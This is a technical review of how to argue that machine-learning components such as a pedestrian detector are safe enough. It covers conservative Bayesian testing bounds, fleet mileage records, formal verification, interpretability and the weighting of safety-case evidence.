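Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors combine prior confidence with test results without claiming to know more than they do. The assessor supplies a single number, t, the prior probability that the software has no dangerous faults.

Fault-free software passes any number of tests. Faulty software fails each demand with some unknown probability p, so it passes n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The total probability of n clean demands is therefore t + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n. Replacing n with n + m gives the probability that the software survives those demands and m more. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance of surviving m more demands after n clean ones:

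[t + (1 − t)(1 − p)^(n+m)] / [t + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n]

The assessor does not know p. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would require a probability distribution over its possible values, which people often choose for mathematical convenience. The conservative method instead uses the single value of p that makes the result lowest. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that no distribution over several values of p gives a lower result.

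The worst p is intermediate, because software with a high p would almost certainly have failed the tests and software with a tiny p would rarely fail later. For t = 0.95 and m = 10n, the worst p is about 0.24/n. Software with that failure rate has a 78% chance of passing the tests and a 91% chance of failing at least once in the next 10n demands. With this p, the formula gives a guaranteed chance of survival of 0.96.

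| Prior probability of no dangerous faults (t) | Guaranteed chance of surviving n more demands | Guaranteed chance of surviving 10n more demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0 | none | none |

Over long periods, most of the guarantee comes from the prior. An assessor with t = 0.95 could guarantee a 0.95 chance of survival before any testing, and the n clean tests raise this only to 0.96 for the next 10n demands. The tests matter more over shorter periods. With t = 0.5, they raise the guarantee for the next n demands from 0.5 to 0.83.

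With t = 0 the formula becomes (1 − p)^m, which gets arbitrarily close to zero as p approaches 1. Software with so high a p would almost certainly have failed the tests. But the assessor has allowed no chance that the software is fault-free, so passing the tests cannot make the assessor more confident that it is.

A network known to miss pedestrians has t = 0. The network in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, misses some people in individual images. It might still never miss a person for a whole encounter, but nobody has good grounds for giving that possibility much weight. The fault-freeness version of the method therefore does not support the detector's safety case.

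### Prior confidence in a failure rate

Zhao and colleagues adapted the method for systems that everyone expects to fail sometimes. Instead of claiming that a vehicle is fault-free, the assessor claims, with prior confidence θ, that its failure rate is no higher than some goal ε. The assessor then wants to show that the rate is below a looser limit, p. After n clean demands, the worst case is that a vehicle that meets the goal only just meets it, and that any other vehicle is only just worse than the limit. The guaranteed confidence in the limit is then:

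θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

They measure failure in deaths per mile, and set the goal at one hundredth of the human rate and the limit at the human rate. An assessor with 90% prior confidence in the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, far fewer than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor with 10% prior confidence needs 476 million, because the method never treats a lack of knowledge as evidence that the car is safe.

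Suppose the goal for the pedestrian detector is one miss in 100,000 encounters, ten times stricter than its limit. If an assessor starts with 90% confidence that the detector meets the goal, about 8,300 encounters without a miss give 95% confidence that it meets the limit. Starting from 50% confidence takes about 33,000 encounters, and starting from 10% takes about 57,000. The 30,000 encounters in the safety case are enough only if the assessor starts with at least 56% confidence that the detector meets the goal. The method cannot support any limit stricter than the goal, however many tests the detector passes.

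So the variant can help justify the detector if someone can justify θ. Ordinary testing is an inefficient way to do that, because showing a rate of one in 100,000 with 90% confidence takes about 230,000 failure-free encounters, more than testing the limit directly. The prior confidence has to come from another source, such as the network's design (which provides little, as the next section explains) or a simpler safety system that can stop the car. Zhao and colleagues rely on such safety systems to justify high priors.

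The conservative method requires many more miles once people die. Kalra and Paddock's approach requires about five billion miles to show a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, and about 43 deaths would be expected over that distance. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with 43 deaths and 90% prior confidence, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles. In the worst case, any car that met the goal would almost never kill anyone, so the deaths are strong evidence that the cars missed it.

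### Bootstrapping from one period to the next

A company could also start by showing that a few cars are likely to be safe for six months, rather than making a claim about the whole life of the fleet. It could then use those six months as evidence for a longer period with more cars. Engineers call this bootstrapping.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 family, which had by then made more than 62 million flights. Flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. These are far too few to predict how the aircraft will perform over its whole life, but together with strong prior confidence they can support a prediction for a small fleet's first six months.

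Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out how fast a fleet can safely grow. With a prior probability of about 0.92 that the vehicles have no dangerous faults, past operation without a mishap gives 95% confidence that five times as much future operation will also be free of mishaps. A year without a mishap therefore covers five more years if the fleet stays the same size, but only about a year and a half if vehicles enter service at a constant rate, because the growing fleet accumulates operation faster. In one of their examples, a fourfold increase in production cuts the period covered from 7.2 years to 4.5.

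Koopman objects that bootstrapping exposes early users to greater risk. Suppose a company accepts a 5% chance of any mishap in each period and drives ten times as many miles in the second period as in the first. The risk per mile can then be ten times higher for the first users. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but consider it ethical because the early risk is still low enough to be adequately safe. They also report that Koopman accepts bootstrapping that starts from justified prior confidence, but not bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience.

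The reply works for the A320 but not for a network with t = 0. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate that even 95% confidence in failure-free operation for a further 4% of the past operating period requires a prior probability of fault-freeness of about 0.07. They don't expect substantial confidence in fault-freeness for cars on public roads, and think the method suits simple vehicles in factories and mines better. They also describe a version that uses a prior bound on the failure rate. It can support a short first period, but over longer periods it never predicts a rate better than the bound. If the bound is one in 1,000, a million demands without a failure do not lower it, and the company needs a different kind of evidence.

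A clean record also becomes impossible as a fleet grows. If the pedestrian detector exactly meets its limit, the fleet of 100,000 cars will miss someone about every four days. In the basic method, a single mishap reduces confidence to zero, even when the detector is as good as its makers claimed.

### Testing around each image

Dong and colleagues tried to get more evidence out of each test image. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), they estimate the probability that a network misclassifies a random input from real use:

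λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input under the operational profile, and I(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The method estimates the profile from a collection of real data. It takes a small region of nearly identical images around each image and measures how often the network errs there. It assumes that every image in a region has the same true label, because images of different objects in real collections are several times further apart than the width of such a region. It weights each region's error rate by how often its images occur and combines the results.

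Suppose three regions hold 70%, 29% and 1% of real inputs, with error rates of zero, one in 10,000 and one in 100. The total is about 1.3 errors per 10,000 inputs, just over the braking target, and more than three-quarters of those errors come from the rarest region. Developers can use this weighting to see where more testing would help most. The team tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle, and hoped that it could supply the prior confidence that Zhao and colleagues' method requires.

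Any mistake in the profile carries over into the estimate, so the problems in the previous section apply here too. The estimate also provides little evidence about unusual scenes, since slightly altered copies of a photograph show the same person in the same coat. If one in 1,000 real inputs falls outside every region and the assessor assumes the worst about it, the estimated error rate can't fall below one in 1,000. Like SMIRK's miss rate, λ measures errors per image, not missed encounters.

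### Driverless fleet records

Driverless cars now cover enough miles to test some of these claims directly. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously. Waymo has since reported about 127 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel through September 2025.

Those miles are enough to compare injury crashes with those of human drivers. US drivers are involved in about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so they would have had nearly 100 over the same distance. Waymo's researchers compared the first 56.7 million miles with human driving in the same cities and found significantly fewer injury crashes at junctions and with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

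A distance of 127 million miles is too short to show that driverless cars match the human death rate. At the 2013 average, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, the upper 95% confidence limit on the driverless death rate would be more than twice the human rate. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. The national average also includes motorways, old cars and drunk drivers, so a fair comparison needs the human death rate for the streets where the driverless cars operate.

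A fleet's safety record is evidence about whole cars. Waymo's cars use laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, so their good record does not show that a camera network alone would miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000. A missed detection also does not appear in crash statistics if the pedestrian steps back.

Before cars drive alone, companies often count disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues argue that a falling count is a poor measure of safety. As the software improves, drivers may pay less attention and fail to step in when they should, and a company judged on the count has an incentive to lower it without making the car safer.

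*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when logs record failures without their type, an assessor who tries to treat them cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. For a braking system, such a log would not show whether the car missed a pedestrian or made an emergency stop when nobody was there. The type is sometimes hard to determine. If a car brakes and nobody is hurt, the engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked.

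### What a software update does to the count

A failure rate describes one version of the software in one setting. When developers retrain the detector, its failure-free record applies to the old version, and strictly speaking the count for the new version starts again from zero. Waymo's total likewise combines miles driven by many versions, and it is evidence about the newest only if the changes did not make the car worse.

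Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's driving record an assessor can count toward a new version. They assumed that the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers under their 90% prior. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. A longer clean record for the old version can even weaken the case for the new one, because it may convince the assessor that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one is worse.

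Moving an unchanged car to a new setting raises the same problem. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a car completes 200 driving scenarios in the new setting without a failure, and the assessor is 90% confident that this setting is no harder than the old one. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in the car's safety only from 0.84 to 0.90. More old evidence adds little, because the assessor's prior doubts limit how high that confidence can go.

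It is hard to justify being certain that an update to a network did no harm, because retraining adjusts weights throughout the network and can break something that used to work. Zhao and colleagues point out that a network can generally improve over time even if some updates make it worse. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini are less sure that this applies to machine learning, where repairs might only move the failure rate up and down.

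Suppose the developers discover in winter that the detector misses people in pale coats, and they retrain it. They can rerun the old 30,000 encounters within hours to check whether the new version misses anyone the old one detected. But those encounters included no people in pale coats, so they cannot show whether the retraining fixed the problem. If the developers add the missed winter encounters to the training data, those cannot serve as independent tests either. To claim one miss in 10,000 for the new version without relying on the old version's record, the developers need 30,000 fresh encounters, and another 30,000 after the next update.

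## Whether a trained network can be understood well enough to trust its design

The third supporting claim in the braking example is that the network's design and training give assessors a reason, apart from the tests, to expect few faults. Under the conservative method, the 30,000 clean encounters are enough only for an assessor who starts with some confidence in the detector. Critics say assessors cannot justify such confidence in a trained network.

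Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when failures must be too rare for tests to measure, engineers need a near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design controls them. Developers find a network's weights by experiment, and the weights don't show why the results are good. The design therefore gives no reason to expect correct behaviour on untested inputs.

The argument is strongest for very demanding targets. Bloomfield and Rushby associate strong assurance with failure rates around one in a billion, modest assurance with one in a million and weak assurance with one in a thousand. The braking detector's limit is two misses per million hours of driving, which is close to the rate for modest assurance.

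### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Engineers can divide what they need to show into three properties. Intent means that the specified behaviour fully and correctly captures what people want. Correctness means that the finished component meets its specification in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the component not needed to meet a requirement has no unacceptable effect. For example, if a program needs only a few trigonometric functions but installs a whole mathematics library, its developers have to show that the rest of the library does no harm. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* that the FAA and NASA are considering these properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit.

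Intent is hard to establish for the braking detector because "detect pedestrians" has no complete specification. Engineers could decide whether the term covers a child in a pushchair or a person behind a shop window, but they could not write a rule that gives the right answer for every image. Adelard observes that if they could, they would probably not need AI. The training labels, which stand in for a specification, may also contradict the written one. If some labellers mark people sitting in bus shelters and others do not, the network learns from two conflicting specifications.

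In reply, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) accepts that a complete specification is infeasible for all but the most trivial learning tasks, and proposes stating safety as a set of constraints that allow a limited amount of error. The limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters is such a constraint, and developers could add limits for children, wheelchair users and people lying down. They would then have to argue that the list omits nothing important. A hand-written pedestrian detector would need the same list, so this part of the objection applies to the task, however the program is written.

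Networks make correctness hard to check in ways that conventional software does not. Reviewers of conventional software trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but no weight in the detector implements a requirement. Testers of conventional software also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised. This measure is almost useless for a network, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace companies, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage.

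Innocuity fails if the network has learned something nobody asked for. Adelard gives the example of a medical network that learns to recognise the hospital's name on X-rays because most of the positive examples came from one hospital. The pedestrian detector might learn to rely on the stripes of a crossing if most people in its training images stand near one, and then do worse elsewhere. In hand-written code, a reviewer could find the line about stripes and delete it. Paul and colleagues say that engineers cannot always identify "parts" of a network and trace them to requirements, so they may not be able to find a part to delete.

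### Why repairing one error changes other answers

Repairing a trained network is difficult because correcting one error can cause another. Suppose a detector scores each object from 0 to 1 on its contrast with the background (c) and on how much its outline resembles a person (s). It reports a person when 2c + s is at least 2. Someone in a pale coat on snow has c = 0.2 and s = 0.9, which gives 1.3, so the detector misses them. Retraining doubles the weight on s, which raises the total to 2.2, and the detector finds them. But the total for a roadside bin with c = 0.7 and s = 0.4 also rises, from 1.8 to 2.2, so the detector reports the bin as a person and the car brakes for it.

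A programmer could instead add a rule that applies only when c is below 0.3, and a reviewer could confirm from the code that the rule does not affect the bin. Retraining a real detector can change millions of weights used for nearly all images. Adelard considers predicting the effect infeasible for all but the simplest models, and warns that even changing the order of the training data can significantly alter the result. Developers can test for new errors, but they cannot rule them out by examining what they changed.

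### Adelard's assessment for the nuclear regulator

ONR has two requirements for computer-based systems. Production excellence covers how well the developers built the system, and independent confidence building covers other people's checks of the finished product. Adelard expects ONR to apply both to systems that use AI, and finds that neural networks cause difficulties with each.

Good practice in conventional development works partly because each stage can reveal faults from the one before. For example, a code review can show that a programmer misread the design. Training has no equivalent step, because nobody translates the design into weights by hand. Developers also disagree about what good practice is, and Adelard expects any definition to become outdated quickly.

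Independent assessors can still analyse the program that runs the network. They might prove that it never crashes, but the same proof would hold for a network with useless weights. To assess the trained weights, they mostly have to feed in inputs and check the outputs, and Adelard doubts that such tests could provide the confidence that ONR expects.

Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. It calls the difficulties of specification and testing "effectively insurmountable" with present technology for all but the simplest applications. Elsewhere in the study it makes the narrower claim that nobody can show that AI components reach the expected levels. Its reasoning supports only the narrower claim, because a network could be very reliable without anyone being able to demonstrate it. The finding is also an expert judgement about current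 methods, so it gives little support to the thesis that no adequate case could ever exist. Adelard would still allow AI in nuclear operations where it lowers the total risk.

### What the aviation industry concluded

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (EUROCAE, 2021) set out to explain why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI in safety-critical systems.

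SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) summarises the problem for the FAA. Conventional engineers start from knowledge of the problem, produce designs that others can read, and write code that traces to functional requirements. Machine learning starts from data, and people cannot directly understand the resulting design or trace it to the system's purpose. The SAE and EUROCAE committee includes manufacturers who want to sell such systems as well as regulators, so this diagnosis does not come only from opponents of the technology.

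The committee nevertheless thinks that new guidance can fill part of the gap. Its draft standard covers networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, with level A for catastrophic failures, and the draft covers nothing above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA, the European aviation regulator, will not initially accept learned components at those levels. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development.

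### What a formal proof covers

Some networks have a precise specification. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, gives one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Engineers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. Even a heavily reduced version of the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table in less space. The standard test set has 45 of these networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons.

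These neurons are ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. Once a verifier fixes which neurons are on and which are off, the network becomes a simple linear formula. Take a network that computes y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). To prove that y never exceeds 1, a verifier can check each combination:

- If both neurons are off, y is 0.
- If only the first is on, y equals x, which is at most 1.
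- If both are on, y is exactly 1.
- The second cannot be on while the first is off.

A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons, so a practical verifier has to rule out huge numbers of them at once. Reluplex, an early verifier built for neural networks, proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. According to Christensen and colleagues, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

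Each proof holds for every input in a stated region, including untested ones. The critics' argument is therefore too broad. For a small network with a precise specification, engineers can have strong reasons to trust a behaviour without understanding what any single weight does.

The ten proven properties do not establish agreement with the whole table, and Christensen and colleagues say that nobody has formally verified such agreement across the complete set of inputs. For simplified collision-avoidance systems, they instead compared their networks with the table at every point on a grid and stored the correct answer wherever the two differed. The networks matched at least 97% of the table, and with the stored corrections the combined system is right at every grid point. The check guarantees nothing between grid points, where real aircraft also fly. An earlier study proved agreement over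 continuous regions, but only at fixed speeds and a single value for the time to closest approach.

A proof about the network also assumes that the table is right and that the rest of the system behaves as expected. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) notes that proofs for the conventional version of the system depend on assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time. If a pilot reacts more slowly than a proof assumes, the proof no longer guarantees that the aircraft will avoid each other.

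A safety case may also need to include how often a property fails. Several tools try to calculate bounds on that probability, but this is difficult. In the experiments in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), one of the three methods compared ran out of time on every ACAS Xu problem, although the networks have only 300 neurons each.

The pedestrian detector is much harder to verify. A colour image with a million pixels contains three million numbers, compared with five inputs for ACAS Xu, and no table lists the right answers. Researchers can instead try to prove that small changes to an image do not change the network's answer, a property called robustness. Bloomfield and Rushby report that these methods have not scaled to a self-driving car's object detector. They add that robustness is the wrong property, since a detector that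 always answers "no person" is perfectly robust.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, reports the latest competition between verification tools on size and speed. Faster tools would help with one of the two obstacles. The other is that large networks lack formal specifications, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, so even a verifier with no limits on size or speed would have no complete statement of correct behaviour to prove.

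### How far interpretability gets

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a network do. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that extracts rules from an ACAS Xu network by finding patterns of neuron values that lead to each piece of advice. For example, a rule might be that the network outputs "strong left" whenever one neuron is above 0.4 and another is zero. An engineer would still have to find out what those neurons represent in terms of aircraft and distances.

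Safety engineers do not think interpretability is advanced enough to meet their needs for larger networks. In June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged progress in linking learned concepts to clusters of neurons, but judged it "still some way from the understanding required for assurance". In March 2026, Adelard wrote that current AI technologies cannot provide a meaningful explanation of a particular output, though it expected that systems designed to be explainable might change this.

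If researchers find a cluster in the pedestrian detector that becomes active whenever a person appears in their sample images, they still do not know whether it would respond to someone in a pale coat, or whether other parts of the network could override it. To establish innocuity, they would have to account for those other parts. Interpretability is already more useful for finding faults than for showing that none remain. For example, if researchers found a cluster that raised the person score whenever it detected crossing stripes, the developers would know what to fix and which new images to collect.

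### Drugs and human drivers

A common reply is that people already trust things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Regulators can rely heavily on drug trials because trials can often rule out the failure rates that matter. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the rule of three puts the rate below about one in 1,000. That may be acceptable for a patient who expects to benefit and can refuse the drug. Safety targets are usually much stricter for pedestrians, who have not agreed to the risk.

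Human drivers are a better comparison, because they already do the job that developers want to give the network. An examiner can license a driver after a short test without knowing how the driver's brain recognises people. The examiner can rely on the record of earlier drivers, whose eyes and brains work in much the same way. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so researchers can measure the human death rate instead of inferring it from theory. A newly trained network has no comparable record, and another network trained on the same images in a different order may behave differently.

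A human driver who overlooks someone in a pale coat endangers people near one car, but if a network has the same flaw, so does every car in a fleet of 100,000 running it. Adelard raises a similar concern about dividing a task among many identical AI systems, since one systematic fault can make all of them fail.

These comparisons show that assessors don't need to understand a system if its track record is long enough to support the safety claim. The critics are right that assessors need to understand it when a safety limit is too strict to confirm by testing, because confidence must then come from another source.

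### Whether a disciplined training process can stand in for design insight

EASA's answer is learning assurance, a set of planned steps to find and correct errors in how a network learns. Developers check that the data suit the intended conditions, keep records that trace each version of the network to its data and training run, and test it on independent data. They must also quantify how much worse it might perform on new inputs. A team that did all this would be more likely to notice that its images contained no wheelchair users.

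Regulators have begun to accept this kind of evidence for less critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on a way to approve a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore it. The network performs a level D function, so its failure would have only minor effects. But the FAA thinks the joint committee's draft standard emphasises the development process too much and the finished network too little. It wants evidence about the deployed system, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

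Paul and colleagues tried to extend the approach to level A. Their hypothetical system uses three cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after landing. A filter blocks images unlike the training data, and engineers check the finished network on a separate set of data. To argue for innocuity, engineers list the ways the network could contribute to an accident and show that a requirement on the network or on a later component deals with each one, rather than trying to show that each part of the network is harmless. For instance, the flight management system must announce a failure if the three estimates of the aircraft's position disagree for ten cycles in a row.

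This is the most developed constructive reply, but Paul and colleagues acknowledge that the network could still give a wrong answer to an ordinary image, and that engineers can hardly prove their list of failures is complete. Three networks trained on similar images might also mistake the same old paint line for the centre line, so their estimates would agree and the alarm would stay silent. The approach relies on components outside the network, so it does not show that the network's own design makes faults unlikely.

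A training process could provide such a reason if it had a good record. Suppose a company had used the same process to make 50 detectors, and later evidence showed that 45 of them missed fewer than one person in 100,000. An assessor could then reasonably be about 90% confident that the next one would do as well on a similar task. Checking one detector against that limit takes about 300,000 encounters without a miss, so checking all 50 would take about 15 million. The imaginary fleet of 100,000 cars would need 15 years to meet that many pedestrians. Several large companies could finish sooner by pooling their results, but they would have to keep the process stable throughout, and Adelard expects AI development methods to keep changing quickly.

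## Whether more evidence gives more confidence

Few companies could wait 15 years for a record like that, so real safety cases combine many weaker items, such as test results, process documents and simulated mileage. The fourth supporting claim in the braking example is that the tests and the design evidence together support the top claim better than either does alone. Critics reply that a large amount of evidence can offer very little support, and that items that share a hidden flaw can all be wrong.

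### Amount, weight, probability and confidence

If a company hands an assessor 200 documents about the pedestrian detector, that number is the amount of evidence. The weight of the evidence is how much more likely those documents would be if the detector met its limit than if it did not. The probability that the detector meets its limit depends on that weight and on what the assessor believed beforehand.

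Two assessors can reach the same probability with different confidence in it. Suppose both start from even odds and arrive at 90%. One relies on a well-studied test whose weight is known to be between eight and ten to one, so the probability must lie between 89% and 91%. The other has guessed a weight that could be anywhere from two to one to a hundred to one, so the probability could lie anywhere between 67% and 99%.

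Safety engineers often use "confidence" to mean the probability that a claim is true. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes a claim from an expert's confidence in it, and a short calculation shows why both matter. Suppose an expert who has seen no tests is 95% sure that the detector misses at most one encounter in 10,000. If the detector misses everyone when that claim is false, the chance of missing the next pedestrian is at most 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1, or about one in 20. The expert's 5% doubt contributes about 500 times as much to that risk as the claimed miss rate does.

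### Measuring the weight of evidence

A confirmation measure is a number for how strongly evidence favours a claim over its negation. One that Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend is Good's measure:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. If the two probabilities are equal, the measure is zero and the evidence does not change the odds of the claim, however much of it there is. Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the evidence gives the odds after it. Because the measure is a logarithm, assessors can add up its values for independent items of evidence.

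Process documents are usually weak evidence. Suppose a company supplies 20 independent records of good practice, such as signed reviews of the training data. Each would exist with probability 0.95 if the detector met its limit and 0.90 if it did not. Each record multiplies the odds that the detector met its limit by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and all 20 together multiply them by about 2.9. An assessor who started at even odds would end about 75% confident. Passing a single test that good detectors pass 90% of the time and bad ones pass 30% of the time would raise the odds slightly more, by a factor of 3.

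The 30,000 clean encounters are much stronger evidence. A detector that misses one person in 100,000 has a 74% chance of producing that result, but a detector that misses one in 5,000 has only a 0.25% chance, so the result favours the good detector by about 300 to one. Against a detector that misses one in 9,000, which is just over the acceptable rate, the ratio is about 21 to one. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the miss rate the assessor would expect from a bad detector.

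*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends a confirmation measure that treats claims and counterclaims symmetrically, so that the user has to consider both.

These technical notes propose it for self-driving cars, where a developer can easily explain why a good detector would pass a test without asking how often a dangerous one would also pass.

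Some assessors instead measure weight as the change in the claim's probability, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes for general-purpose AI models. This change depends on the starting probability. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of three to one raises a probability of 50% to 75%, but raises one of 95% only to about 98%.

### When two test sets share a flaw

Weights of evidence can be added only if the items are independent. Suppose the company has two test sets, and each comes out clean with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.09 if it is false. Each clean result favours the claim ten to one. If the sets are independent, the two results together favour it a hundred to one, and an assessor who started at even odds reaches 99% confidence.

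Now suppose that one campaign collected both sets and one team labelled them, leaving out people in pale coats. The same labelling error hides misses in both sets, so a bad detector still has a 0.09 chance of passing both. If good detectors also pass or fail both sets together, the ratio stays at ten to one and the probability of the claim is 91%. If good detectors fail the two sets separately, by bad luck, their chance of passing both is only 0.81, so the ratio falls to nine to one and the probability is 90%, slightly lower than after one clean set.

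Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar comparison. If testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and an independent analysis of the code gives 90%, they multiply the doubts, 5% and 10%, to get 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the analysis only removes concerns that testing has already removed, the combined confidence stays at 95%. Two sources that each give 49% could together give anything from 49% to 98%, depending on how much they overlap.

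The usual tree diagram of a safety case hides this kind of overlap because it puts items that depend on the same person or tool on separate branches. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna became interested in the problem after a company issued a safety case and then found that a piece of its test equipment had been out of calibration. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (2025), they recorded who had produced and approved each item of evidence in an example case for a train control system, 42 items in all. One person had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting that person's approvals cut the calculated confidence in the top claim by about 68%. For the braking detector, the equivalent might be a single labelling tool that the company used for every data set.

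### How good news can lower confidence

Regulators sometimes ask for two separate arguments for one claim, in the hope that one will hold if the other fails. Littlewood and Wright (2007) examined this practice mathematically in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. They modelled a safety system that should fail on at most one demand in 1,000. One argument rested on failure-free tests, and the other on a successful check that the system met its specification.

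Testing may miss failures if the oracle (the means of judging whether each output was right) is faulty, and verification may rely on a wrong specification. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assumed that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes verification against a wrong specification.

The two arguments together often give more confidence than either alone. In one example, doubt about the claim was 12% with either argument and 4.5% with both. But with other starting beliefs, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered the probability of the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%. A run that long without a failure could mean that the system is very reliable or that the test oracle overlooks failures, and the probability of a faulty oracle rose from 0.6% to 47%. This made the claim less likely because the assessor believed that a faulty oracle and a wrong specification tend to occur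 together, and that a wrong specification makes a dangerous system more likely.

In another example, the assessor began with 80% confidence in the claim. Successful verification alone raised this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone raised it to 99.96%. Both together gave only 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests made the assessor less sure. The assessor thought that a fault-free system was unlikely and that verification would catch nearly any fault, so a pass had only about a 1% chance if the specification was correct. A pass was certain if the specification was wrong, so passing multiplied the odds of a wrong specification by about 90.

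Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs in these examples, such as initial near certainty that the specification is correct. They do not say how often the effect occurs in practice. They also proved that failure-free tests can never lower the probability that a system is perfect, because a perfect system always passes. This result does not help the case for a network that everyone expects to miss someone eventually.

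In the braking example, the effect arises from less unusual beliefs. Suppose an assessor thinks the test labels are 95% likely to be sound. If they are, the detector has a 95% chance of meeting its limit, and a detector that meets it typically misses one person in 15,000. If the labels are faulty, the test cannot show any misses, and the detector has only a 20% chance of meeting the limit because it learned from similar labels. Before the test, the probability of the claim is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 91%.

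The assessor expects a good detector to miss about two people in 30,000 encounters, so a good detector has only a 14% chance of missing none. If the labels are faulty, the test is certain to record no misses. After 30,000 encounters with no recorded misses, the probability that the labels are faulty therefore rises from 5% to 29%, and the probability that the claim is true falls to 77%. Another 30,000 such encounters, with labels from the same source, would lower the probability of the claim to 40%.

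Checking the labels would help far more than running those extra tests. If a separate team relabeled a sample after the first 30,000 encounters and found nothing wrong, the probability that the claim is true would rise to 98%, assuming faulty labels would pass this check only one time in 20.

### Accuracy, robustness, simulated miles and coverage

Average accuracy is the most familiar of the figures that developers often offer for learned components, and a dangerous detector can score well on it. If one in 1,000 people in the test images wears a pale coat, a detector that misses all of them loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. A pass mark of 95% would hardly ever separate that detector from a good one, so passing it gives almost no support to a claim about rare misses.

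A detector that misses a person in a pale coat may also miss that person in every slightly altered copy of the image, and so get a high robustness score because its wrong answer stays the same. Neuron coverage is even weaker evidence, because a few ordinary images can be enough to exercise nearly all the neurons in a dangerous network as easily as in a safe one. P(E | C) and P(E | not C) are then both close to 1, and the measure is close to zero. The number of types of road scene the developers tested is some evidence, provided that dangerous detectors tend to fail in at least one of the listed types.

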